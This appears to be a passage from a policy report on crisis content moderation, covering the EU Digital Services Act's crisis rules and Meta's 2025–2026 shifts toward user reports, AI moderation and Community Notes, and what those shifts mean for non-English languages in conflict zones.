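The crisis rules in the EU's Digital Services Act have legal force, unlike Meta's protocol. Article 36 applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. On the recommendation of a board of national regulators, the European Commission can then require the largest platforms and search engines to:

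1. assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat
2. take effective and proportionate measures to reduce that contribution
3. report to the Commission on what they have done

The company chooses the measures. They can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. The rule covers a service, including an AI assistant, only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has formally designated it.

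Article 48 lets the Commission invite companies to draw up voluntary protocols before a crisis. A company might agree to display official information, appoint an emergency contact and move more staff to moderation. The protocol must state who activates it, how long the measures last and how it protects fundamental rights. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022), which draws lessons from similar arrangements against violent extremism, raises concerns about those rights. For example, a government with the power to declare a crisis may be tempted to use it during a protest.

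The Commission had an early occasion to use Article 36 when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and war followed. It instead sent formal requests for information to X, Meta and TikTok under its ordinary powers. The requests could reveal what the companies had done but did not require them to change their services during the war.

A war in Sudan or Ethiopia would not activate Article 36 unless it seriously threatened the EU. The Act's language rules are similarly limited, since large platforms must report how many reviewers they have for each official EU language but not for languages such as Amharic or Burmese. Still, the rule shows that a law can make companies publish these figures. Meta also describes its reviewers' language skills in a report it publishes for Türkiye.

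### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Meta relaxed several of its rules in January 2025. The Oversight Board reported that reviewers' guidance had previously banned generalisations such as calling a religious group "killers" or saying that its members "kill". The new guidance still bans "killers" but allows "kill", although in a civil war either wording can serve as incitement. Reviewers would find this distinction hard to apply consistently in English, let alone through machine translation.

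Meta also describes a company-wide move away from automated detection and towards user reports, which it says will reduce mistakes. Fewer wrongful removals would benefit people such as the Arab users whose posts Facebook deleted in 2021. But the change favours languages in which many people report posts. In languages where few people do, Meta may detect less harmful content even as more is posted.

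Meta announced in May 2026 that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in the teams that deal with abuse. In June, reports emerged that it planned to give 90% of content moderation to AI, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, a network of digital rights groups. APC warns against the cuts, citing past failures such as those during the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka, when Facebook had two people to review Sinhala posts.

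These failures happened when people did most of the reviewing, so they are not direct evidence against AI review. A current model might well handle Sinhala better than two overworked people. The danger is losing the few speakers who could tell when the model was wrong, and the contacts trusted partners rely on. The Oversight Board wrote in its 2026 ruling on the Haifa video that many partners already found Meta less responsive, partly because of staff cuts.

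Reporting a post may also work less well in South Asian languages, which would be a problem for companies that rely on user reports. Gamage and colleagues studied deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh in a paper in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026). They found that deepfakes in South Asian languages stayed online after people reported them, while platforms removed equivalent ones in English.

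Meta has also replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, and is considering the change elsewhere. Volunteers write notes that add context to a post, and software publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In March 2026 the Board advised Meta on where not to introduce the system. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends keeping it out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and delaying it where Meta cannot support the languages people use. The Board gave several reasons:

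- Notes can appear too late to stop a rumour.
- Armed groups or governments can coordinate volunteers to publish propaganda as a note.
- People who have lost their internet connection cannot write or rate notes.
- The software may measure disagreement along a single line, such as left and right, and miss the ethnic or religious division that drives the violence. A note that misrepresents a minority could then pass as a consensus.

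Experience on X supports the concern about speed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 1,060 posts published around the time of the UK riots by five accounts that spread false information, and found that only one post had a note. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos also concluded that the notes had failed to reduce the harm from false information. Submissions to the Board presented evidence that notes on X are much less likely to appear in languages other than English.

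In June 2026 Meta said it would follow the advice in part. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2025), the company will consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed, but it did not name any countries it would leave out. Meta says it will continue to remove false claims that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. That rule relies on trusted partners, so its effectiveness depends on how well Meta responds to them. An AI developer that uses user ratings to correct answers in a language has a similar problem if most raters belong to one side.

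Language also affects which cases reach the Board and how. In the same journal issue, Endalkachew Chala analysed 147 of its decisions and found that English-language cases had a procedural advantage, although language did not affect the outcome. The Board's detailed rulings on the crisis protocol in Britain and in the Israel–Iran war both concern posts with English text, so outsiders know most about how the protocol works in English, the language for which Meta is best prepared.
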